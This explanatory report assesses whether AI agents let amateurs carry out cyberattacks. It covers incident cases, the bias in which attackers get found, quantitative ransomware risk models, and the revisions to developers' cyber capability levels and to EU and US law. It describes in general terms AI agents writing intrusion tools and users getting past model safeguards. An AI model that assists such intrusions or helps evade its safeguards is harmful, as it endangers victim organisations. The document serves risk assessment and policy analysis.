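Attacks on office networks have come closer to causing severe harm. In several organisations, the firewall attacker obtained a complete set of passwords and a list of backup servers, and so was in a similar position to the criminals just before they locked the Irish health service's computers. Ransomware was already for sale, so deploying it would have required more willingness than skill. If one of those organisations had been a badly protected hospital group, a person of low to medium skill might have caused severe harm. This is the most worrying inference from the cases, although Amazon's evidence can't show whether the attacker would have managed to deploy ransomware.

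How independently an AI agent works is a poor guide to the damage it causes. Anthropic noted that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated. Automation makes an attack cheaper and easier to repeat, but the damage depends mostly on the victim and what the attacker wants. An agent that breaks into a hundred small online shops may do less harm than a careful criminal who breaks into one hospital's network.

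### Judging skill from what attackers leave behind

Investigators rarely meet the attacker, so they infer skill from instructions, code, mistakes and results. AI has made each of these harder to interpret. AWS observed that the number and variety of tools on the firewall attacker's server would once have suggested a well-funded team. Anthropic similarly concluded that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

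Investigators may mistake a capable criminal for a beginner if the criminal types short instructions and lets an agent write untidy code. They may also mistake an amateur for an expert if the amateur's agent finds an unusual flaw, and they will count the attack as professional work if they never recover the instructions. Amateurs could already have carried out some of the attacks that nobody connects with AI or low skill.

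Failed attacks reveal more about an attacker's skill than successful ones, because an agent's success is weak evidence about its user. When an attacker has an accurate plan but doesn't know how to fix a broken tool, the failure shows the limits of the attacker's knowledge. Only the firewall case provides much evidence of this kind. As agents get better at fixing their own mistakes, fewer attackers will leave such evidence.

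Security firms that publish these reports benefit when attacks look frightening, and AI developers that publish them may want their models to appear powerful and their monitoring effective. But a developer gains nothing from admitting that criminals used its product to break into hospitals or political parties, so the basic facts are more believable than the broad conclusions. For example, Anthropic's 2026 report has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers," but the evidence in it is a handful of cases, some of which involve people with considerable skill.

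### Which attackers researchers find

Careless attackers are easier to find. The firewall attacker and the users of Cairn left their systems open to the internet, and the man with 14 victims stored his records on someone else's computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, published a study of records that attackers' AI programs had left behind. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), those attackers ranged from beginners to experts and had exposed the records by accident.

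Known cases can overstate the share of beginners if beginners are more likely to leave their records exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 attackers use AI, 200 of them beginners and 800 experienced. If 10 per cent of the beginners and 2 per cent of the experienced attackers leave their records exposed, researchers will find 20 beginners and 16 experienced attackers. Beginners would then make up 56 per cent of the known cases but only 20 per cent of the attackers.

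A second problem is that investigators treat carelessness as evidence of low skill. If carelessness is also what lets them find attackers, nearly everyone they find will seem unskilled. Experienced people make careless mistakes too. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran a system that searched 1.8 million mobile apps for passwords, but exposed the address of one of his own servers.

AI companies can find attackers who haven't left anything exposed, because they can see their users' accounts. But they see only their own users, not people who run a model on their own hardware. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said its 2026 cases were its most notable and novel, and weren't typical of misuse. In the larger sample that Guru and colleagues studied, few of the banned accounts had used Claude to move through a network.

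Amateurs who fail are probably the largest group missing from the reported cases, because a failed attack leaves no victim to call an investigator. The cases can therefore show that low-skilled people sometimes succeed with AI, but not how often. If one beginner broke into 14 companies and nobody else had tried, AI would be an extraordinary help to beginners, but if 10,000 others had tried and failed, it would be a very modest one.

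### What would have happened without AI

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what they would have achieved without it, and a reported attack shows only the first. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by looking at how AI changed an attacker's speed, scale and depth of access, but it has to imagine how the attack would have gone without AI.

In August 2026 Gambit Security reported on Aur0ra, an extortion group that had used the AI coding agent Cursor against seven organisations. Its victims included an Argentine distributor of medicines and a title insurer in Louisiana, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that Gambit's Eyal Sela thought AI had probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster". At those speeds, 30 hours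 of work would take between 20 and 23. Sela's estimate is an informed guess from reading the logs. It suggests that AI saved a useful amount of time for a working criminal group that could already attack companies, rather than giving it a new ability.

The firewall attacker could probably have got into some of the 600 devices without AI, since trying common passwords on exposed firewalls is an old method and free tools for it existed long before chatbots. But the attacker would have had much more trouble building the tools to exploit what the devices contained. At the Mexican utility, a person could have searched for the name of the industrial software and learned what it did in a few minutes, if they had thought to look.

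The case of the 14 companies is harder to explain without AI. The agent chose the methods, wrote the code and dealt with problems, and the attacker's instructions contain little sign that he could have done these things himself. Without AI, he might still have reached some easy victims by using ready-made scripts or joining a gang, but it seems unlikely that he would have reached the same 14 companies.

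If Google DeepMind's 2024 definition sets an absolute test, this case is good evidence that a low-skilled person with an agent can break into companies and steal data, though it falls well short of a severe attack. If the definition compares AI with other means, whether AI enabled the man depends on what he would have done without it, which logs cannot record.

Account bans could partly test whether an attacker depends on AI. When an AI company bans a user who seems to depend on its model, investigators could follow that person's activity on criminal forums to see whether the work stops, gets worse or continues unchanged. If a ransomware seller's updates ended on the day of the ban, that would be better evidence of dependence than the seller's conversations with Claude. But a banned user can steal another account or switch to a different company's model, and some would stop because they knew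 someone was watching.

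## Models that estimate the added risk

Risk models are meant to estimate how much more harm a government should expect next year. They use estimates of who attacks, how often, how successfully and how much damage they cause. Test scores and incident reports aren't enough for this, because a test score only measures what an AI system can do in an exercise and an incident report only describes what one attacker did.

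### Expected annual harm

The basic formula multiplies four numbers:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success.

As an invented example, suppose 100 attackers each make 2 attempts a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. Two attacks succeed in an average year, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attackers and triples the success rate, the expected harm rises to $12 million a year (200 × 2 × 0.03 × $1 million).

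Doubling the attackers alone would have added $2 million, and tripling the success rate alone would have added $4 million. Together they add $10 million, because the new attackers also have the higher success rate. This assumes that the new attackers are as skilled as the existing ones, but amateurs may not be. If the new attackers succeed only 1 per cent of the time even with AI, the total is $8 million.

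A rare, severe attack can add more to the expected harm than all the ordinary attacks combined. If the original example also included a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody causes $10 billion of damage, the expected annual harm would rise by $10 million, five times the amount from ordinary attacks, even though a century would probably pass without such an event. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the increase would be only $1 million. Records of past cyberattacks are too short to tell these two chances apart, so the least certain number in the calculation can have the largest effect on the total.

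### Nine scenarios without an amateur attack on infrastructure

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published two papers that apply this formula to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method: choose scenarios, break each one into numbers that can be estimated, estimate what those numbers would be without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate how the numbers change with the indicators, and combine the results. They object that AI developers set limits on what a model can do without measuring the resulting risk. US aviation rules, by comparison, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

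*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It described attackers using RAND's five-level scale (OC1 to OC5).

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur criminal with several days and up to $1,000 | Diverting a company's invoice payments through deceptive emails |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data and demanding payment; stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
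| OC3: about ten experienced people with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4: a leading state-sponsored group | Cutting off power at a mid-size utility; cutting off power at a large utility |
| OC5: a top state unit | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer |

No scenario has an amateur attacking infrastructure, the case Google DeepMind's 2024 level describes. The researchers dropped this case as unrealistic, reasoning that hobbyists generally can't attack such targets. That seems too sweeping for badly protected ones, since a group with little technical skill made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe in 2024.

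The omission also has a mathematical reason. If no beginner attacks a uranium-processing plant today, to use the researchers' example, the numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and any percentage increase from AI would leave them at zero. A modeller would instead have to justify an absolute number of future attackers, which is harder than estimating a percentage increase.

Yet even a tiny chance of success could matter in this missing scenario. Suppose 1,000 amateurs a year tried to cause a severe outage, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. About one would succeed every ten years. If AI raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, nearly every attempt would still fail, but about one a year would succeed.

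The researchers also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine is partly a result of this selection.

### A baseline for ransomware

For each scenario, the researchers listed the attack's steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, spreading through the network and sending data out. They treated every step as necessary, so they multiplied the steps' chances of success. They then estimated all four numbers in the formula for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

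The paper uses ransomware attacks on small companies as its example. To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers started with about 700 individuals and groups that rent ransomware and assumed that about 200 of them were ten-person groups. They then kept only those that attack small companies, both steal and lock data, and get in through flaws in internet-facing software, which left about 10 groups.

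They estimated 150 attempts a year from how much work ten people can do, 350 from known successes, and 400 from how often a group needs a success to stay motivated, and they settled on 200. Nine steps had a chance of success below 100 per cent, ranging from 50 to 90 per cent, and multiplying these gives a 6.4 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. The ransom averages $165,000 across all victims, since about 30 per cent pay and their average payment is $550,000. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million per successful attack.

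The expected annual harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

These inputs are very uncertain. The researchers thought the number of groups could plausibly be from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts from 75 to 500. Their estimate of 350 attempts assumed that about 10 per cent succeed, but with their own figure of 6.4 per cent, the estimate would have been about 550.

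As a check, they scaled up the groups' ransom income to cover all such criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put global ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the estimated damage, and errors in different factors could have cancelled out.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

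The researchers used two sets of tasks as indicators of AI ability. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them, and a language model ranked its tasks by difficulty. The estimators imagined an AI system that could solve a particular task and all easier ones, and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had it.

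Some factors had no suitable benchmark. The researchers used Cybench as a proxy for the chance that a victim pays, because its cryptography tasks may indicate how well criminals can lock files. But those tasks hardly test the ability to negotiate a ransom.

The researchers also had to approximate where a real AI system falls on the difficulty scale. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

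Human experts estimated the effect of AI in the small-company ransomware scenario through a Delphi study. In a traditional Delphi study, experts make anonymous estimates, see what the others think and estimate again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert considered ten factors at five levels of task difficulty, which made 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

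Covering all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the estimates for the other eight. They gave it five roles, such as malware analyst and network defence specialist. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling, to combine the estimates. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a range of possible losses and the likelihood of each. Because all the values in one repetition come from the same expert, the simulation preserves any tendency of that expert to guess high or low.

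### The estimated uplift

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it was tested on. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The table gives the most likely values for the small-company ransomware scenario, with Claude's estimates in the two AI columns. The success rates and totals in those columns come from multiplying the most likely values together.

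| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected annual harm | $102 million | About $260 million | About $600 million |

With the AI available in October 2025, no single factor doubles, but the total is about two and a half times the baseline. The increase in the chance of success is also spread over several steps. For example, the chance of getting in rises from 60 to 66 per cent, and the chance of spreading through the network rises from 65 to 70 per cent.

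The researchers warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, because it ignores the shape of each range. In their simulation, the most likely total was $103 million with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million with the hypothetical system. The first figure has a 90 per cent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so the model's estimate of the actual amount is very uncertain.

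The nine human experts expected AI to increase the total by much more than Claude estimated, and in some comparisons by more than ten times as much. Claude's estimates of the chances at each step were close to theirs, within 6 per cent on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, Claude's estimates were up to 70 per cent lower.

The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for the amateur invoice fraud, which is far from a severe attack. Claude attributed this increase to AI's existing ability to help research targets and write personalised emails. Across the scenarios, the researchers found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the size of the increase, although the invoice fraud result fits the idea that AI helps the least skilled most.

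In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by a top state unit and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. Claude's reasons included the possibility that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way the researchers calculated averages. For quantities, they used the formula

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

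Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The average is 13.5. If the most likely number with AI is also 10, but with limits of 8 and 12, the average is 10. The number of attackers then seems to fall by about a quarter, although the most likely number hasn't changed. Claude's ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, so some of the estimated decreases may not be real.

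Claude's estimates for attacks on power utilities assumed that the AI of October 2025 couldn't meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve every task probably could. With such a system, the number of attackers rose more for large utilities than for small ones, while successful attacks rose more against small utilities. These estimates are about state-sponsored groups, so they don't show what an amateur could do with the same system.

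### Which factors drive the increase

None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attacks grew most in the scenarios of amateur invoice fraud and data theft for extortion. Attempts per attacker never contributed most, partly because more attacks would attract more attention from the police. AI helped most with the attack steps of getting in, running hostile code and causing the final effect.

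The number of attackers matters most for the question of amateurs, and the nine experts disagreed about it. Some argued that the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, once a leading ransomware group, asked people who wanted to use its service for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously when they recognise the group's name. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, published code, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement.

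Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that defenders have long relied on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that attackers can pursue only a limited number of targets because sophisticated attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time. Irregular says AI is starting to change this. The argument is most convincing when applied to expert attackers, who could use the time they save to attack more targets.

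### How reliable the estimates are

The estimates come from only nine experts and cover one of the nine scenarios. Some of their answers were also odd. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders attackers, and another gave the same estimate for every level of task difficulty. Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data is missing, and that publishing the numbers lets critics see where they disagree. They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

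The link between benchmark scores and real attacks is a bigger weakness, because no data exists to verify it. The researchers reply that trials with real people are expensive, are impossible for some attackers, such as state spies, and can measure only existing AI. Those are good reasons to use benchmarks for future systems and state attackers, but trials with novices are feasible. Aguirre and colleagues published their novice trial too late for these papers, but a new risk model could use such results. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper reports that Righetti and Halstead have already estimated how a given result in a biology uplift trial would change the chance of an epidemic.

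A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the likely impact of Mythos Preview. The critic suggested describing a specific AI system to experts and asking them directly how likely an attacker would be to succeed with it. The authors agreed that their reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and said they were adding other evidence, such as results from cyber ranges like AISI's and records of real incidents.

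Benchmarks also have a maximum score, so once an AI system solves every task, a more capable successor gets the same estimate of harm.

Data on severe attacks is especially sparse. Murray and colleagues asked for estimates of average damage, and they acknowledge that people struggle to account for rare catastrophes in an average. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately in future, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount.

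GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help attackers develop worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, so one release can harm thousands of organisations. The basic formula fits such worms poorly because one successful attempt may cause more damage than all the others combined.

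Defenders also adapt. In the invented example, AI raised the expected harm from $2 million to $12 million. If defenders used AI to halve the attackers' success rate, the harm would fall to $6 million, and if they cut the rate to a sixth, it would return to $2 million. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, though they say the models could include these responses. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to update their threat models regularly as the balance between attackers and defenders changes.

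The estimates also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. The researchers justify this by noting that determined people can still get round the safeguards of leading models. They suggest adding a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That factor could matter a lot for amateurs, because they may be less able than professionals to get round safeguards or run a modified model themselves.

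### Forecasts about low-skilled attackers

Government forecasts rarely give numbers, but some of their conclusions can be compared with these estimates. Claude's estimates show the largest increase for invoice fraud by amateurs, which agrees with the NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would significantly help unskilled attackers deceive people. The two may not be independent, since Claude could have learned from the NCSC's forecast.

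If skilled criminals sell AI tools to novices, as the NCSC expected in 2025, the number of attackers in the formula would increase without anyone becoming more skilled. The barriers to joining a ransomware operation would matter less, because novices would only need to pay for a tool.

Neither NCSC forecast gives a probability that an amateur will carry out a severe attack, so later events could hardly prove them wrong. For this reason, Murray and colleagues criticise predictions that use words such as "significantly", and argue that anyone could check a predicted tenfold rise in damage against later records. Their own ransomware estimates would be much harder to check. Claude's figures imply that AI has increased the number of groups from 10 to 12, but nobody could detect that change when the number without AI might have been anywhere from 1 to 40.

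## Capability levels as developers have written them

The wording of a capability level determines what a company has to test and when it has to add safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced its level about amateurs after less than nine months. The new levels, like those at other companies, mostly describe what the model can do or how much harm it could add, without mentioning the attacker.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

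In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had one cyber level for models that could enable amateurs to carry out severe attacks and another, called "autonomy", for models that could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations. If a model approached either level before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause the model's release or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests.

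Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) replaced the amateur level with "Cyber uplift level 1", which no longer mentioned amateurs. A model reached this level if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. The explanation described "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could attack critical businesses, government bodies and infrastructure for less money. The autonomy level remained, but it was now also defined by reduced cost, with full automation as only one example of how a model might reduce it.

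A tenfold reduction in cost is a demanding test. In the cost estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues, even making weaponization free would divide the average cost by only about 1.6. The five most expensive stages accounted for about 91 per cent of the cost, so a model would have to make all five almost free to divide it by ten. These are averages over very different attacks, and an attack with one dominant cost could be much easier to make cheaper.

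Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) merged the two levels. A model now reaches cyber uplift level 1 when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The new text has no tenfold figure and does not specify an attacker. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the most rigorous governance and safeguards.

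Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) kept this wording but recommended better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The framework raised its recommendation from RAND's security level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour. The company thought state hackers might want such a model, but it also thought still higher security would hinder innovation too much, partly because defenders could also use AI to limit the damage from a theft.

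Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. The company set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for a model's ability to evade human control, but none for cyberattacks. A model that enabled amateurs to cut off water in a few small towns might therefore reach no cyber level, unless enough such attacks added up to severe harm. A staff member of the research organisation GovAI complains in Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the framework doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm for weapons. The cyber level has the same problem, because the company still gives no figure for "severe".

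### What the change gains and loses

The main improvement is that the level now covers professionals. A model that made state hackers ten times as productive could cause enormous damage without enabling any amateurs, and the 2024 amateur level would not have covered it. Google DeepMind also no longer has to decide who counts as an amateur or whether a crude attack on a power station is "sophisticated".

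Amateurs still count under the new wording, but only through their contribution to the total harm. Suppose 100 professional groups each have a 1 per cent chance of carrying out a severe attack in a given year, and a model raises that chance to 2 per cent. That adds one severe attack a year on average. If the model instead gives 10,000 amateurs, who previously had no chance, a 1-in-10,000 chance each, that also adds one a year on average. The two cases count the same under the current level, but they are quite different for a government, because police and intelligence agencies can watch 100 known groups but not 10,000 strangers.

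The change also makes it harder to check whether a model has reached the level. A level defined by what amateurs can do could at least be studied with an experiment like RAND's trial. Estimating added expected harm also requires the much less certain numbers in risk models like those of Murray and colleagues.

The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" also has two readings. It could mean that the added expected harm must itself be severe. In the earlier example, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion attack added only $10 million a year to the expected harm, which few people would call severe for a whole country, so on this reading the model hasn't reached the level. The phrase could also mean that severe attacks have become more likely, in which case the model may have reached it. The second reading seems closer to the framework's purpose, since the company says its levels are for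 models that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind omits the type of attacker only from its levels for cyber and manipulation. Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still refers to "low to medium resourced actors". The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to include in their threat models the abilities of attackers ranging from novices to the most advanced groups. Google DeepMind may do this internally, since it says it has developed specific scenarios for each kind of risk, but its published cyber level doesn't show which attackers those scenarios include.

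The baseline without generative AI makes the level stricter in one way, because a company can't keep its models below the level indefinitely by making each one only slightly more helpful than the last. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1 per cent of the time without generative AI, 4 per cent with a free older model and 5 per cent with a new one. The new model adds one percentage point over the free model, but four over the baseline.

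Google DeepMind may still use the smaller figure when it decides whether to release the model, because it then considers what other public models can do and how well their safeguards work. If a similar model with weak safeguards is already available, the company can argue that its own adds little risk. Each release may then be defensible by itself, even though the releases of several companies reasoning this way could together help attackers substantially.

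### Levels at other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two cyber levels. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

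OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at its High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI defines both of its cyber levels mainly by what a model can do, without mentioning the attacker's skill. Its High level for biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind drew much the same distinction between weapons and cyberattacks.

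Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* starts from three cyber outcomes the company wants to prevent: the automated compromise of a company network with best-practice protection, the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from scams. Meta's response depends on how much a model contributes. If the model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta can't reduce the risk, it stops development. If the model gives significant help but isn't enough to carry out the scenario, Meta doesn't release it until safeguards have lowered the risk.

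The word "uniquely" in Meta's definition of its highest category makes that category hard to reach once a competitor has released a similar model. Google DeepMind's baseline is nearly the opposite, because it counts everything generative AI has added.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 has no formal cyber level that triggers particular safeguards. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, and it covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with California law. In April 2026 it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, even though the main policy had no formal cyber level. But outsiders can't easily tell in advance what result would lead Anthropic to restrict another model.

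METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that need such a policy. Its cyber tier covers models that could carry out damaging attacks by themselves for no more than human experts would cost. To meet the test for this tier, a model must succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

That was beyond the models of August 2025 but probably isn't any more, given Mythos Preview's results on AISI's longest tasks. METR warns that its tiers are only examples and that the safeguards it lists may not be enough. Its draft recommends RAND's security level 3 for model weights, which is higher than Google DeepMind's level 2+.

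The table compares the texts. Anthropic isn't in it because its main policy has no cyber level.

| Level | Attacker | Target | What the model does by itself | Harm | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2024, autonomy | Not named | Organisations with weak security | The whole attack | Cheap attacks on a large scale | Plans safeguards; may pause release or development |
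| Google 2024, enablement | Amateur | High-impact targets such as infrastructure | Not specified | Severe | The same |
| Google February 2025, uplift | Fairly well resourced, in the explanation | Critical businesses, government, infrastructure | Not specified | High impact at a tenth of the cost | Written safety argument before general release; security level 2 |
| Google 2026, uplift | Not named | Not named | Not specified | More expected harm at severe scale | Written safety argument before wide release; security level 2+ |
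| OpenAI High | Not named | Reasonably well-defended systems, or flaws that matter in practice | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | Severe | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI Critical | Not named | Hardened systems | Finds and exploits flaws, or attacks from a broad goal | Severe, in a new way | Safeguards during development as well |
| Meta 2025 | Not named | Well-protected companies, popular software, victims of scams | Whole attacks or discovery of flaws, except for scams | Catastrophic | Holds back release, or stops development |
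| METR example | Not named | Not named | The whole attack | Damaging | Security level 3 before development; identity checks and monitoring before release |

Only one of the eight levels mentions amateurs. The levels that require autonomy may still cover the risk from amateurs, because a user needs little skill to direct a model that can attack a hardened network when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's Critical level describes a similar model. But a level based on autonomy could miss a model that guides a beginner through an attack if the beginner carries out each step.

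### How companies have applied the levels

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* called this a precaution, since the company didn't have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The designation therefore shows only that OpenAI could no longer be confident the model was below High. It doesn't establish that the model could automate attacks on well-defended targets.

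In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The model later succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range when given little more than a broad goal, which fits the part of the definition about attacking from such a goal. Irregular's weaker results on fully hardened targets fit the definition less well, but OpenAI decides what counts as "hardened".

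Google reached a more hedged conclusion about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's statement that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" cyber uplift level 1 ("unmitigated" means without safeguards). Google did not say that the model had reached the level, or even that it was definitely approaching it, so it would be wrong to report this as Google's first confirmed model at the level.

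Google added safeguards all the same. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), it first gave the model to vetted defenders, who, like its own teams, got a version without cyber restrictions. About two weeks later, it opened the restricted version to paying subscribers and developers worldwide. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that in Google's internal tests, the restricted version refused dangerous requests, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Google also checks requests as they arrive and monitors the model's reasoning so it can end a conversation that becomes dangerous.

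Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing of the model's cyber abilities and separate tests of whether users can bypass its safeguards. The second kind matters particularly for amateurs, who may be less able than professionals to get past the safeguards.

In late October, Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's successor, to a small group of cybersecurity experts. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon scored higher than Argon on cyber tests and has the same layers of safeguards, but it reports no new finding on the capability level. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching that level, so it probably can't rule this out for a stronger model either.

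None of these designations is a finding about amateurs. Google explains its level in terms of attackers pursuing high-impact attacks. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its cyber risk work as estimating how far a model could reduce the cost of such attacks. A model can reach that level by saving a skilled group several months' work. The OpenAI designations are more relevant because they concern what a model can do alone, but OpenAI could assign them without testing any beginners.

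### What European and US law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta declined to sign. As METR restates the code, companies must always assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This wording covers amateurs, although Google removed that word from its own capability level.

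The code requires companies to define risk tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier that their models haven't yet reached. Companies decide where to set the tiers. The cyber tier in METR's template is one option and has no legal force.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far below OpenAI's for severe harm, so an attack that caused $5 billion in damage would be catastrophic under the law but wouldn't reach OpenAI's financial threshold.

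However, the law's clause on cyberattacks is narrow, covering those that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An amateur who followed a chatbot's advice step by step would be directing the attack, so the clause might not apply. It would probably apply if the amateur gave an agent a goal and left it to run unsupervised.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it doesn't prescribe a cyber capability level. Under both laws, regulators can hold a company to its own framework, but they will have little to enforce if the capability levels in it are vague.

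### Companies as judges of their own models

The companies write all of these levels, test their own models against them and decide what the results mean. A company that finds its model has reached a level may have to delay a release while competitors go ahead. Words such as "sufficient", "severe" and "hardened" leave the company room to decide that the model hasn't reached it. The company can also rewrite the level. Google DeepMind changed its cyber levels, or the security attached to them, three times in less than two years. Nothing in those versions shows that it did this to avoid finding that a model had reached a level, but outsiders can't compare models over time when the standard keeps changing.

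The GovAI staff member's review makes the objection more specific. The framework lets the company involve outside experts "as needed", but Frontier Risk points out that it doesn't specify when the company would involve them, what they would see or what role they would have. The framework also doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic has gone somewhat further by promising outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

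thezvi is worried by the growing use of "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgement. He thinks this can work at a company that takes safety seriously but fails completely at one that only wants to look safe. His view is that the decisions of the three leading companies have been reasonable so far, though none is willing to commit itself to a rule.

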